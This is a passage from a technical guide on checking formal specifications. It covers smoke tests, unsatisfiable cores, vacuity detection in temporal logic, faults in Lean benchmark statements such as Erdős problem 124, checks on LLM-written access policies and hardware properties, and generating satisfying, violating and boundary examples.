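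A smoke test finds a contradiction only if the solver can prove it within the time limit, and if time runs out, Frama-C counts the test as passed. Blanchard and colleagues describe a project at the company Thales to verify smart card software, with more than 7,000 lines of C and 30,000 lines of specification. Frama-C generated 2,350 smoke tests, and 37 of them raised an alarm with a limit of two seconds per test. Five of those alarms disappeared with a one-second limit, and limits of up to ten seconds produced no new ones. The tests added about 20 minutes to a proof that took more than four hours.

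The Certora Prover, a verifier for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), has a similar check. A Certora rule lists requirements, may call the contract's functions, and ends with a claim about the result. The check ignores the claim and looks for any case that reaches the end of the rule. Without this check, the Prover marks a rule with contradictory requirements as verified, according to Certora's *Vacuity*.

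Such a contradiction can be hard to see. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives a rule that deposits money, transfers it, and claims that the recipient's balance is then positive. The rule uses the same transaction data for both steps. The deposit fails if no money is attached to the transaction, and the transfer fails if any is, so no case reaches the claim. This contradiction depends on the contract's code as well as the rule, so it is close to the next section's subject, properties that hold for the wrong reason.

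### Looking at what a proof used

Dafny looks for contradictions differently. To prove a claim, it gives the solver all the assumptions together with the negation of the claim. If these cannot all be true at once, the claim follows from the assumptions. Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a smaller set of these statements that already conflict. If the core does not include the negation of the claim, the assumptions are contradictory and could have proved anything, so Dafny issues a warning.

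Dafny can use the same information to find redundant assumptions. In one of its examples, a binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range it searches. The precondition requires the list to be sorted, but Dafny warns that no proof used this requirement. The method has no postcondition, so Dafny proves only that it never reads outside the list, which is true whatever the order of the items. The precondition is correct, and the warning draws attention to the missing postcondition, which should require the search to return the correct position.

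This analysis can add about 30% to verification time. It also misses some faults, because the core may include statements that the proof did not need. Dafny's developers nevertheless report that it gave useful warnings for every large code base they tried.

Certora also checks individual claims. If x belongs to a number type that excludes negative values, the claim "if x < 5, then x ≥ 0" is true, but the condition is unnecessary because x is always at least 0. Certora suggests that the writer may have meant to allow negative values. The claim "if x < 0, then x ≥ 5" also passes, because its condition is never met. The Prover can flag both claims, along with requirements that exclude nothing new and claims that are true of everything.

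According to these sources, Dafny, Frama-C and Certora run their sanity checks only if the user turns them on. A report of successful verification may not include any of these checks, so anyone judging a review should ask which options the team used.

### Access policies written by a language model

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that checks an AI agent's requests to use tools, such as one that issues refunds. An administrator can describe a rule in English, and the service converts it into Cedar, a formal language for access policies.

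AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the conversion as a loop. A language model writes the policy, and a program checks that the tools and fields it mentions exist. A second program, Cedar Analysis, translates the policy into a mathematical formula and looks for logical errors. Any errors it finds guide corrections. AWS says the loop significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

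AWS gives three examples of errors that the analysis detects.

- **An impossible condition.** A rule permits refunds if the customer's tier is "Gold" and also "Platinum". No customer has both, so the rule never permits anything. The policy needed "or".
- **A condition that is always true.** A rule permits bulk discounts if the order is for at least 100 items, or for fewer than 100 items, or if the customer is a platinum member. It permits every order.
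- **A rule that another rule overrides.** One rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers. Another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. In Cedar a "forbid" rule always wins, so the first rule has no effect.

In the third example, each rule makes sense alone, and the analysis has to search for a request that the "permit" rule covers and no "forbid" rule blocks. This is why AWS checks a new policy together with the existing ones. AWS's *CreatePolicy* states that, by default, the service refuses to create a policy if the analysis finds any problem. Users can choose to ignore the findings.

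If a model had written "Gold" where the company meant "Platinum", the rule could pass all these checks, so AWS's instructions for writing policies in English include a step where the user verifies that the generated policies match the requirements.

### Contradictions and counterexamples in mathematics

Mathematicians face the same problem when they write theorems for a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that checks every step of a proof. A theorem's hypotheses correspond to a precondition and its conclusion to a postcondition. If the hypotheses contradict each other, the theorem is easy to prove but worthless. If the statement is false, no proof exists, and finding a small counterexample may save months of trying to prove it.

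Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers, including several versions of some collections. The checks covered about 10,000 problems and produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically certified faults such as counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. Many of the others concern Lean's unusual arithmetic, in which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and 2 divided by 0 is 0. The totals are not error rates, because the versions overlap and some findings are false alarms.

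A program can look for contradictory hypotheses by replacing the conclusion with "false" and trying to prove the resulting statement, much as a smoke test does. One older problem in the audit required N to be the shortest period of a repeating sequence. The Lean version required that no smaller number be a period. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting any sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a smaller period. No sequence could meet the hypotheses, so the theorem had a trivial proof.

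The search for counterexamples tries concrete values. Another problem in the audit states that if whole numbers x and y satisfy x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, then x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The English version defines u as y − 2x, but the Lean version lets u be any whole number. With x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0, the hypothesis is true and the conclusion becomes 0 = 1. Adding the definition of u would not fix the statement, because the English version also swaps x and u in the conclusion.

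Isabelle has two built-in tools that search for counterexamples. Quickcheck tests a statement on many values, and Nitpick turns it into constraints for a model finder. Either may miss a counterexample if the smallest one is very large or infinite.

A stronger test is to have an AI prover try to both prove and disprove each statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements including 1,642 open research problems, regularly does this with AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. When people inspect the results, they mostly find faults in the statements rather than new mathematics. The project has corrected 291 unfaithful statements so far, though not all of them were found this way.

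### The case of Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, an AI prover settled a published problem through a flaw in its statement. The problem, number 124 on a website of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, concerns sums of powers of whole numbers. Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version from *Formal Conjectures* to Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, which found a proof within hours. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a Lean forum whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem would first have to confirm that the statement was correct.

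Erdős posed the problem in three papers but omitted a key condition in two of them. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that without this condition, the answer follows from Brown's criterion. Brown's criterion is a known test for whether sums of a sequence's terms can produce every whole number. Nobody had noticed the connection before Aristotle found its proof. The proof is valid, but it solves an easier problem than the one Erdős presumably had in mind.

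The Lean version also added an unintended hypothesis. According to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle's proof did not use it, so it made no difference. The important mistake was already in the English text, so even a perfect translation would have preserved it.

None of the five checks would have detected the missing condition. The hypotheses were consistent, and the statement was true without being trivial. The best clue was that an Erdős problem had turned out to be so easy.

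Sometimes the intended meaning of a problem is too unclear to compare a statement with. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes another problem that Aristotle solved, in January 2026. When the problem's first proof appeared, the wording on the website was vague and it was unclear what Erdős had meant.

### When an alarm is not an error

All 37 alarms in the Thales project were false. They flagged code that could not run under the team's assumptions for that version, for reasons the team understood. Programmers often include such code deliberately. A function may check for division by zero even though its precondition excludes zero, and smart-card software may contain branches that run only if an attacker tampers with the hardware.

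Redundant rules can be deliberate. A company may forbid refunds above $1,000 even though no rule currently permits them, in case someone later adds a permission that is too broad. A specification may also repeat a condition to make a clause easier to read. Certora recommends starting with its basic checks because its advanced checks sometimes flag correct rules.

When a team accepts an alarm, it should record the reason rather than switch off the check. In Frama-C, a programmer can mark a branch as intentionally unreachable, and the verifier must then prove that it is. If somebody later relaxes the precondition so that the branch can run, the proof fails and the team learns that the recorded reason no longer holds. Dafny has a similar mark for proofs by contradiction, where the assumptions are meant to contradict each other.

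### What a clean result leaves untested

The parental-leave rule from the first section, which fails to exclude unqualified employees, passes all five checks.

| Check | Result for the parental-leave rule |
|---|---|
| Satisfiability | The rule has no precondition, so every employee is a permitted input. |
| Feasibility | Granting leave is a valid output for every employee. |
| Triviality | The rule forbids refusing leave to a qualified employee. |
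| Redundancy | There is only one clause, and it excludes something. |
| Dead rule | The rule applies to a full-time employee with 12 months of tenure. |

The rule is still wrong in three of the eight cases. The faulty sorting specification, which accepts an empty list as the sorted version of any input, also passes these checks, because they can establish only that a specification is consistent and excludes some outputs.

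## Detecting properties that hold for the wrong reason

A specification can pass every check in the previous section and still place no real constraint on the system. The property "every request is eventually granted" is consistent, and it is nontrivial because it rules out any trace in which a request is never granted. But it also holds in a system where no request ever occurs. The model checker reports the same success for that system as for one that receives requests and grants them all, and it gives no counterexample to inspect in either case.

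A property passes vacuously when the system satisfies it but some part of the property plays no role in the result. Detecting a vacuous pass requires the system as well as the specification, so the check comes after the model checker has found that the property holds.

### The replacement test

To make "plays no role" exact, let M be the system, φ the property and ψ a part of φ. Write φ[ψ ← x] for the property with x in place of ψ. The part ψ does not affect φ in M if M satisfies φ[ψ ← x] for every x. M satisfies φ vacuously if it satisfies φ and at least one part of φ does not affect φ in M. In a system without requests, "eventually granted" does not affect the property, so an engineer could replace it with "eventually refused" and the model checker would still report success.

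Infinitely many replacements are possible, but trying one is enough for a single occurrence of a part. The choice depends on the occurrence's polarity, which is positive if the occurrence stands under an even number of negations (including zero) and negative if the number is odd. "If a, then b" means "not a, or b", so a has negative polarity and b has positive polarity.

Making a positive part of a property true in more situations can only make the property easier to satisfy, while doing the same to a negative part can only make it harder. Replacing a positive part with false, or a negative part with true, therefore makes the property as hard to satisfy as possible. If the property still holds after that replacement, it holds after any other. The test has five steps.

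1. Check that the system satisfies the property.
2. Pick one occurrence of a part and work out its polarity.
3. Replace it with false if it is positive and with true if it is negative. This gives a stronger property.
4. Run the model checker on the stronger property.
5. If the stronger property holds, the original pass was vacuous and this part is idle. If it fails, the part matters, and the counterexample shows a case where it does.

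### A small arbiter

An arbiter is a circuit that decides which client may use a shared resource, such as a memory bus. This one serves a single client and has three states.

| State | Request | Grant | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | off | off | Idle, Waiting |
| Waiting | on | off | Granted |
| Granted | off | on | Idle |

The property is "always (request implies eventually grant)". If whoever built the model forgot to connect the request wire, the request signal is always off, so the arbiter never leaves Idle and the property holds. The table compares this arbiter with the repaired one and with a third that raises the grant on every second step, whether or not its client requests it.

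| Property checked | Disconnected | Repaired | Grants on a timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original property | holds | holds | holds |
| "eventually grant" replaced by false: no request ever occurs | holds: **vacuous** | fails | fails |
| "request" replaced by true: there is always another grant to come | fails | fails | holds: **vacuous** |

Unlike the original property, the two stronger ones can distinguish the three arbiters. In the disconnected arbiter, the grant is the idle part because there are never any requests. Once the wire is connected, both stronger properties fail, as they should.

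In the arbiter with the timer, the request is the part of the property that has no effect on whether it holds. Only someone who knows what the designers intended can say whether that is a fault. They may have wanted a fixed rota, or the rota may waste bus time on a client that has nothing to send.

### What to show a reviewer after a pass

When the repaired arbiter fails the property "no request ever occurs", the model checker returns a counterexample such as this one.

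| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | off | on | off | off |
| Grant | off | off | on | off |

The trace must contain a request, because it violates "no request ever occurs". It must also contain a grant at or after that request, because the model checker has already shown that every trace of the arbiter, including this one, satisfies the original property. Researchers call such a trace an interesting witness. It shows a case where the property applies and holds. A reviewer should see one after every pass, because otherwise only failed runs give people a concrete example to judge.

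A witness may also reveal a fault that the property does not cover. In this trace, the property allows the grant to arrive at step 3, after the client has dropped its request. A person who knows the bus may object that a client must hold its request until the arbiter grants it, in which case either the design or the specification needs another rule.

This trace violates both stronger properties, since no more grants come after step 3. A single trace is not always enough. Suppose the property is "the light is always red or green" and the system has two traces, one always red and the other always green. Removing either colour makes the property fail, but only on the trace of that colour, so both traces are needed to show that both colours matter. The safe course is to keep one counterexample for each replacement and show them all, without duplicates.

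### From one replacement to all of them

In 1994, Beatty and Bryant described the simplest kind of vacuous pass, in which a conditional property holds only because its "if" part, the antecedent, is never true. They called this antecedent failure. Engineers guarded against it by hand, writing a second property for each conditional one to confirm that the condition could occur. In *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (2003), Armoni, Fix and colleagues believed that this unsystematic practice was still prevalent in industry.

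Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, automated the check in 1997. They reported that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, a figure Gurfinkel and Chechik quote in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). The IBM team added that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment, which is the part of the model that supplies the inputs.

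The 20% figure is a summary of several years of experience at one laboratory, not a count from a defined sample, and it describes first runs, when models are least refined. It still shows that the problem was common among specialists who wrote their properties by hand.

The IBM method made one replacement per property and worked only for a restricted class of properties. Kupferman and Vardi removed both limits in 1999. Their method covers LTL and richer logics, and uses the polarity rule above to test any part of the property. They did not establish whether the extra replacements were worth the time.

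In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi examined that question using a model of a floating-point multiplier, a circuit that multiplies numbers with fractional parts and takes three clock cycles per result. Most of its properties had the form "whenever p holds, q holds three cycles later". The IBM method replaces q with false and checks whether p ever occurs. Here p occurs in the first cycle, so the method reported no problem.

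Purandare and Somenzi then replaced every smallest component of each formula in turn. One property said that if an operation starts and both inputs are valid, the output is valid, where "valid" excludes certain very small numbers that the multiplier does not handle. Of 24 replacements in this property, 20 produced a stronger property that still held. Reading these turned up three things:

- The environment never assigned a value to the input that starts the multiplier.
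- The highest bit of the exponent could be wrong, because the calculation could overflow.
- The output was always valid, whatever the inputs, so the condition about the inputs was unnecessary.

The first is a fault in the environment, the second a fault in the design, and the third a reason to strengthen the specification. In another circuit, the same analysis found no errors but suggested a stronger property. These cases were selected, so they show what kinds of problems and improvements a thorough check can find, but not how often it finds them.

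### What the check costs

Each replacement needs one more run of the model checker, so the total time is at most roughly the time of the original check multiplied by the number of parts in the property. For LTL, the time for each run grows linearly with the size of the system but exponentially with the length of the property.

A witness for a single replacement takes no extra computation, because the model checker produces it when the stronger property fails. A single trace on which every part of the property matters is harder to find. For LTL, deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows moderately with problem size, but the time may grow exponentially.

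Armoni and colleagues at Intel measured how long vacuity checking takes on seven properties from processor designs. They checked between 2 and 129 stronger versions of each property. The check finished for six properties, taking between 1.1 and 26 times as long as the original proof. About a quarter of the 81 stronger versions of those six properties also held. The check of the seventh property, which had 129 versions, ran out of time after more than 18 hours.

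A bounded model checker is often a faster way to show that a property does not hold vacuously. It looks only for counterexamples up to a certain length, and the property passes the vacuity check if every stronger version of it has a counterexample. For one Intel property, the proof took about ten minutes and the ordinary vacuity check took four and a half hours, but the bounded model checker refuted all four stronger versions in 25 seconds. It is less useful when a stronger version holds, because it keeps searching. The ordinary model checker can then check the versions that remain.

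Some replacements are also unnecessary. Replacing "grant" with false makes "eventually grant" false too, so one run covers both parts for the arbiter. Purandare and Somenzi save more by checking a property and all its replacements in a single pass that reuses intermediate results. They report very little overhead, and occasionally a faster run than the original check alone. Their method is for CTL, a temporal logic that can also state that something happens on at least one path.

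The order of the replacements affects how easily people can understand the result. If a part is idle, so is everything inside it. Armoni and colleagues therefore start with the largest parts and examine a part's components only if that part matters. At Intel, a property about events in consecutive cycles passed because a wrong assumption about the environment held one signal at false. The cause was clear from the report on a large part, but a report on one signal deep inside that part was much harder to read. In the worst case, this order takes twice as many runs as checking only the smallest parts.

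### When a part occurs more than once

The polarity rule applies to one occurrence at a time. In the property "whenever the alarm is on, it is still on in the next state", "alarm" occurs twice, first with negative and then with positive polarity, so neither true nor false is the hardest replacement for both occurrences. Replacing both with true, or both with false, gives a statement that always holds. A tool that tried only these two replacements would call the property vacuous in every system, which is wrong because an alarm that comes on and goes off again violates it.

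Armoni and colleagues solve this by adding a free signal x to the model, which may switch on or off at any step, independently of everything else. The tool replaces every occurrence of the part with x and runs the model checker once. If the property still holds, no pattern of values for that part can break it, so the part is idle. This method adds only one variable to the model.

This check does not replace the single-occurrence test, because each can find faults that the other misses.

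| Property | System | One occurrence at a time | All occurrences together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the alarm is on, the alarm is on | the alarm is sometimes on and sometimes off | finds nothing | "alarm" is idle |
| The power is on now, and it is on whenever the motor runs | the motor never runs | the second "power" is idle | finds nothing |

Nobody would write the first property in that form, but two long expressions can look different and mean the same thing. In the second property, "power" as a whole matters because of the first half of the sentence, which hides the fact that the second half is never used. Armoni and colleagues recommend running both checks. Their Intel example was of the second kind.

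### The dispute over definitions

Under the IBM definition, a pass is vacuous if the property still holds whatever formula replaces the part being checked. The result can depend on irrelevant details of the model. Suppose the alarm is always on and is the only signal in the model. Any formula about it is then either true at every step or false at every step, so "Whenever the alarm is on, it is still on in the next state" holds under every replacement and counts as vacuous. If someone adds an unrelated fan that runs for one step and then stops, replacing "alarm" with "fan" makes the property fail. The pass then no longer counts as vacuous, although neither the alarm nor the property has changed.

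Armoni and colleagues compared three definitions, which differ in what may take the place of the part.

| What may replace the part | Assessment by Armoni and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Any formula in the specification language | depends on unrelated signals and on how expressive the language is; no known efficient method |
| Any signal whose value depends only on the system's current state | calls too many properties vacuous; impractical for large systems |
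| Any signal, free to change at every step | stable, and about as hard as model checking |

They chose the third, trace vacuity. Gurfinkel and Chechik agree with this choice for LTL, but show that trace vacuity is itself sensitive to irrelevant changes in branching-time logics such as CTL. They propose bisimulation vacuity, which avoids this problem. Detecting it generally takes much more computation, but is no harder than model checking for the large class of properties that concern what happens on every path.

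Most reviewers can ignore this dispute because Armoni and colleagues proved that their three definitions agree whenever all occurrences of a part have the same polarity, as is always true of a part that occurs only once. When the occurrences have mixed polarity in an LTL property, the free signal is the sensible choice.

Ben-David, Copty and colleagues observe in *Vacuity in practice* that some definitions of vacuity need slow algorithms and that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. Engineers may therefore wait a long time for results that do not interest them. This differs from the "always" in the IBM paper, which Ben-David also helped to write. The two papers are easier to reconcile given that the IBM method made only one, rather drastic replacement, whereas later methods report every detail that has no effect on the result. *Vacuity in practice* focuses on antecedent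 failure extended over time, which is close to the original problem of a trigger that never occurs.

A team with little time should therefore start by checking whether each conditional property's trigger ever occurs. It can check the smaller parts later if the system is important enough. Checking only the triggers can miss faults, as it would have in the multiplier, where the triggers did occur and the faults were elsewhere.

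### Properties that are idle in every system

Sometimes a specification exists before any system does, and the team intends to build the system from it, or to have a program generate one. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, extend the idea of vacuity to this case. A property is inherently vacuous if replacing one of its parts with a free signal gives an equivalent property. Their example has two clauses:

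- Whenever the system is busy, a grant eventually follows.
- Whenever the system is not busy, a grant eventually follows.

Together the two clauses mean that there is always another grant to come, and replacing "busy" with any other signal would not change this. The redundancy check from the previous section would not detect the problem, because neither clause implies the other. Someone presumably mentioned "busy" for a reason, perhaps to allow a longer deadline during busy periods, and the specification has lost that distinction.

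A second example is harder to understand: "either the system is not busy, and it is busy until an acknowledgement comes; or it is busy and there is an acknowledgement". In the first half, the system is not busy now, so "busy until" can hold only if the acknowledgement comes now. The second half also requires an acknowledgement now, so the whole sentence means "there is an acknowledgement now".

Fisman and colleagues prove that a property is inherently vacuous exactly when it passes vacuously in every system that satisfies it, even if the same part is not required to be idle in each system. To see why one part must be idle in all of them, suppose that none is. Then for each part, there is a system that satisfies the property and in which that part matters. Combine these systems into one that may start as any of them. The combined system still satisfies the property, but every part now matters,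 so the property does not pass vacuously there.

To test a part, a solver looks for a trace that satisfies the property but violates the version with the free signal. If no such trace exists, the part is idle. For LTL, this test is about as hard as checking whether the property is satisfiable. The test is far harder when the specification describes a system that must respond to inputs it does not control, but it is still no harder than checking whether some system can meet the specification.

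Fisman and colleagues concede that no designer would write their examples as they stand, but they argue that the same patterns arise in real specifications, where the formulas are longer and people lose track of how the signals are related. There seems to be no published figure for how often these patterns arise that is comparable to IBM's 20%. The test doesn't need a system, so it can run alongside the other sanity checks on a machine-written draft.

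### Vacuity checks on properties written by a language model

Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025) built vacuity checking into LASA, a system that uses language models to write security properties for chips. They call the check essential because earlier systems of this kind often produced vacuous properties.

1. It summarises the chip's code and retrieves relevant passages from the documentation.
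2. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, writes security properties.
3. A vacuity check discards those that appear vacuous.
4. The model translates the remaining properties into SystemVerilog Assertions, a standard language for hardware properties.
5. JasperGold, a commercial verification tool, tries to prove each assertion and measures how much of the design the assertions exercise.
6. If this coverage is below 80%, the model writes more properties.

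The researchers applied LASA to eight components from two open-source chip designs. The totals across all eight were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Properties generated | 450 |
| Judged relevant and correct in meaning | 377 |
| Passed the vacuity check | 357 |
| Correct after translation into assertions | 348 |

The vacuity check removed 20 of the 377 properties, or about 5%. Average coverage was about 88%. LASA also found five bugs in a version of the OpenTitan chip with planted faults, including one that leaked a secret key through a readable register.

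The 5% is not directly comparable with IBM's 20% because the two figures come from different tests. IBM replaced part of the property and ran a model checker. According to the prompts that Ankireddy and colleagues print, LASA gives a language model nine "vacuity checking rules" and has it judge whether each property is vacuous. The rules are theorems from the research literature. The first relates idleness to the true and false replacements, but several others state only how much time or memory some computation needs, which doesn't help determine whether a particular property is vacuous. The paper is also inconsistent about how to apply the rules. One prompt requires a property to fail at least one rule to count as non-vacuous, but elsewhere the paper treats a property that violates a rule as vacuous.

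LASA discarded a property stating that whenever a counter is above 1, it goes down by one in the next cycle. Ankireddy and colleagues call this property "potentially vacuous" because its condition never occurs if the counter is stuck at 0 or 1. A model checker could determine whether the counter is stuck in a given circuit by searching for a trace in which it goes above 1. If such a trace exists, LASA may have discarded a useful property. Conversely, a property that reads sensibly may refer to a signal that the design never raises, which cannot be detected from the property's text alone.

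The 357 properties are therefore those that a language model did not flag as suspicious, and some may still pass vacuously. The coverage figures are a partial safeguard because they come from JasperGold, but they are totals for a component and do not show whether any single property is vacuous. LASA already runs a model checker on every assertion, so it could add the replacement test at that point. A team that uses a similar system should ask which program decided that a property was not vacuous.

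### Alarms that do not matter

An alarm can be correct but useless. Purandare and Somenzi give an example from the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which philosophers around a table share chopsticks with their neighbours. Each philosopher holds no chopstick, the left one, the right one or both. The property requires that two neighbours never hold the same chopstick, and it refers to a philosopher holding the right one as being in the state "right" or the state "both". If the model stores each chopstick as a separate yes-or-no value, the property is longer than necessary, because "right or both" means that the value for the right chopstick is yes. The check therefore reports idle parts, but the shorter version has the same meaning, and the longer one may be easier to read.

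Other vacuous passes are desirable. Suppose a rule for a lift says that if the door opens while the lift is moving, the brakes engage. If the door can never open while the lift is moving, the rule passes vacuously, and nobody would want to change the lift just to make the pass non-vacuous. But the same vacuity warning would appear if the model had left out the door's faults, and then the check would not have tested whether the brakes engage.

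The model checker cannot distinguish these two situations, so someone has to ask a person who can. The question should be about the system, such as "Can the door ever open while the lift is moving, for instance after a fault?" If the answer is no, the team records the reason and keeps the rule. If the answer is yes, the team adds the missing behaviour to the model. At Intel, the checks were most useful in a similar situation, when engineers had simplified a design to make it small enough for the model checker and removed something the property depended on.

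### Faults that raise no alarm

The replacement test looks for parts of a property that do not affect whether it holds, so it cannot detect a missing requirement. An arbiter that waits a million steps before each grant, or answers ten requests with one grant, satisfies "every request is eventually granted" non-vacuously. If the intent included a deadline or one grant per request, the specification is too weak, and only a reviewer who sees such a case will object. The witness shows such a case only by chance, since the model checker may instead return a trace with a single, prompt grant.

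A single occurrence of a trigger also satisfies the test. If a faulty model lets a client make a request in the first step and never again, the stronger property "no request ever occurs" fails, so the original property's pass looks sound. The multiplier's triggers caused the IBM method to give a misleading result in much the same way.

A disconnected signal can go undetected even when the tool replaces every part. Suppose an arbiter serves clients A and B, and its one property is that whenever A or B makes a request, a grant eventually follows. A's wire works, but B's is disconnected.

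| Part replaced | Stronger property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "eventually grant" by false | neither client ever makes a request | fails, because A does |
| "A requests" by true | there is always another grant to come | fails when nobody asks |
| "B requests" by true | there is always another grant to come | fails when nobody asks |

All the stronger properties fail, so the test reports no vacuity, even though B never makes a request. The test misses this because it only tries replacements that make the property harder to satisfy. Dropping B from the condition would make the property easier to satisfy, and any system that satisfies a property also satisfies an easier version, so checking that replacement would reveal nothing.

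Writing a separate property for each client solves the problem, because the property for B then passes vacuously. A team that prefers to keep the combined property can have the model checker search for one trace in which A makes a request and another in which B does. It will find no trace for B, which exposes the disconnected wire.

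## Generating satisfying, violating and boundary examples

A solver returns a case that meets whatever formula it receives, so a team decides what reviewers see by choosing the formula. Suppose the specification is a conjunction of constraints C₁ to Cₙ. Let D be the facts about the structure of every case, for instance that tenure is a whole number of months and that no person is also a file. A satisfying example is any solution of

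D ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ.

### Breaking one constraint at a time

The obvious way to find a violating example is to negate this whole formula. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, explain why this works badly. They needed forbidden cases for a study in which people worked out hidden rules from examples. One set of rules described imaginary creatures, blobs, at a meal:

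- Exactly two blobs eat.
- A blob sings to at most one other blob.
- If a blob sings while it eats, the blob it sings to also eats.
- Blobs never sing in a circle.

A case that violates the conjunction may break all four rules at once. It may also break D, for example by making a blob a piece of food, which would only confuse a reviewer. And the solver may produce many cases before it finds one that breaks a particular rule.

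Four rules can be broken in 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations, and only four of these break a single rule. A case that breaks several rules is a poor test. A reviewer who rejects it may object to only one of the violations, so the other rules could be too strong without anyone noticing.

Dyer and colleagues instead ran a separate search for each rule and kept everything else true:

D ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Cᵢ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ.

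Every solution is a case that only Cᵢ forbids, so if a reviewer would allow it, Cᵢ is too strong.

The query has no solution if D and the other constraints imply Cᵢ, which is the redundancy that the sanity checks look for. Dyer and colleagues designed their rules to be independent, so they always got a solution. But a machine-written specification may well state the same constraint twice in different words. Then neither clause's query has a solution, and the team has to negate both clauses together. A solver that searches only up to a size limit may also miss solutions above that limit.

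For a function, every query should require the precondition to hold. Otherwise the solver may return an input to which the specification does not apply.

### Queries for the parental-leave rule

The faulty rule from the first section, "(full-time and tenure ≥ 12) implies eligible", is a single constraint, so it has one violating query, for an employee who is full-time, has at least 12 months of tenure and is not eligible. The satisfying query may return a case that does not reveal the fault.

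A team can direct the search by asking for each combination of the rule's condition and its result.

| Condition | Result | A possible example | Written rule | Company's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| met | leave | full-time, 12 months, gets leave | allows | allows |
| met | no leave | full-time, 12 months, refused | forbids | forbids |
| not met | leave | part-time, 30 months, gets leave | **allows** | **forbids** |
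| not met | no leave | part-time, 3 months, refused | allows | allows |

The third query exposes the error whichever solution the solver returns, because the company wants to forbid every case of that kind. The same four queries work for any rule of the form "if A, then B", and you can write them without guessing what the mistake might be.

Suppose the company then repairs the rule by writing three clauses: qualified employees are eligible, eligible employees are full-time, and eligible employees have at least 12 months of tenure. Breaking one clause at a time gives three cases:

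- a full-time employee with 12 months who is refused leave
- a part-time employee with 12 months who gets it
- a full-time employee with 11 months who gets it

Negating all three together might instead produce an example in which a part-time employee with 11 months of tenure gets leave. A reviewer would reject that example, but the rejection would not show whether the company cares about hours, tenure or both.

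### Finding the boundary

A solver can find a threshold by looking for two cases that differ by one unit and receive different verdicts. Write S(f, t, e) for "the rule allows a case with full-time status f, tenure t and eligibility e". The query is

S(f, t, e) ∧ ¬S(f, t + 1, e).

The second half describes a case that the rule forbids, which requires f = yes, e = no and t + 1 ≥ 12. With those values of f and e, the first half requires t < 12. The only solution is t = 11, so the solver returns a full-time employee whom the company may refuse at 11 months but not at 12. If the rule were mistakenly written as "more than 12 months", the pair would be 12 and 13, and a reviewer would object that someone with 12 months should not be refused.

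Searching in the other direction, for a case that the rule forbids at t but allows at t + 1, is also worthwhile. The company believes it may not grant leave at 11 months but may at 12, so the search should find such a case. It finds none, which shows that the written rule never prevents the company from granting leave.

The step between two boundary examples should be the smallest difference that matters. If the company counts tenure in days, a pair of examples one month apart leaves about 30 days untested. Continuous quantities such as distance have no next value, so the team has to choose a step.

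If a solver can't handle the formula but a program can evaluate single cases, the team can also find a boundary by repeated halving. They start with one allowed and one forbidden value, test the value midway between them, and repeat with the half whose endpoints get different verdicts. Between 0 and 600 months, this takes about ten tests. It finds only one boundary, even if there are several. A solver that can handle the formula can find them all by excluding each boundary it has found and searching again until none remain.

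### Examples of behaviour over time

Suppose a specification for a lift has two constraints:

- C₁: whenever the lift is moving, the door is closed.
- C₂: whenever someone calls the lift, the door eventually opens.

The solver now searches for a trace by choosing values for the three signals (call, door and motion) in each of k states, and a state l to which the trace returns after state k. Breaking one constraint at a time could give these two traces, each with k = 2 and l = 2.

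| Query | State 1 | State 2, repeated for ever |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ true, C₂ false | call, door closed, lift still | no call, door closed, lift still |
| C₁ false, C₂ true | call, door open, lift moving | no call, door closed, lift still |

No finite sequence of states can violate C₂, because the door might still open in the next state. The first trace violates C₂ only because its loop rules this out. The second trace violates C₁ in its first state, and nothing later can undo this.

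The loop also lets a solver check "eventually" over a finite number of states. From state i onwards, the trace visits exactly the states numbered min(i, l) or higher. C₂ is therefore false if and only if some state i has a call and the door is closed in every state j ≥ min(i, l). In the first trace, i = 1 and l = 2, so the solver has to check states 1 and 2.

A time limit has a boundary, as tenure does. If the door must open within five steps of a call, the pair to show is two otherwise similar traces, one where the door opens on the fifth step and one where it opens on the sixth.

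A team that has only a model checker can run the same searches. The newsletter Computer Things points out that, in theory, finding an example of something is the same as finding a counterexample to its negation. The team describes a system in which every signal can change freely and asks the model checker to prove that no trace meets the query. Any counterexample is a trace that does meet it. *Pardinus*, by Macedo, Brunel and colleagues, presents a model finder that accepts linear temporal logic directly and can step through solutions one after another.

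### Choosing among many solutions

Most queries have more solutions than anyone will read. Dyer and colleagues recorded about 41,000 searches by students in an introductory course on formal methods. When the students looked at more than one example from a search, they viewed a median of five and rarely more than 12, so the order of the examples matters a great deal.

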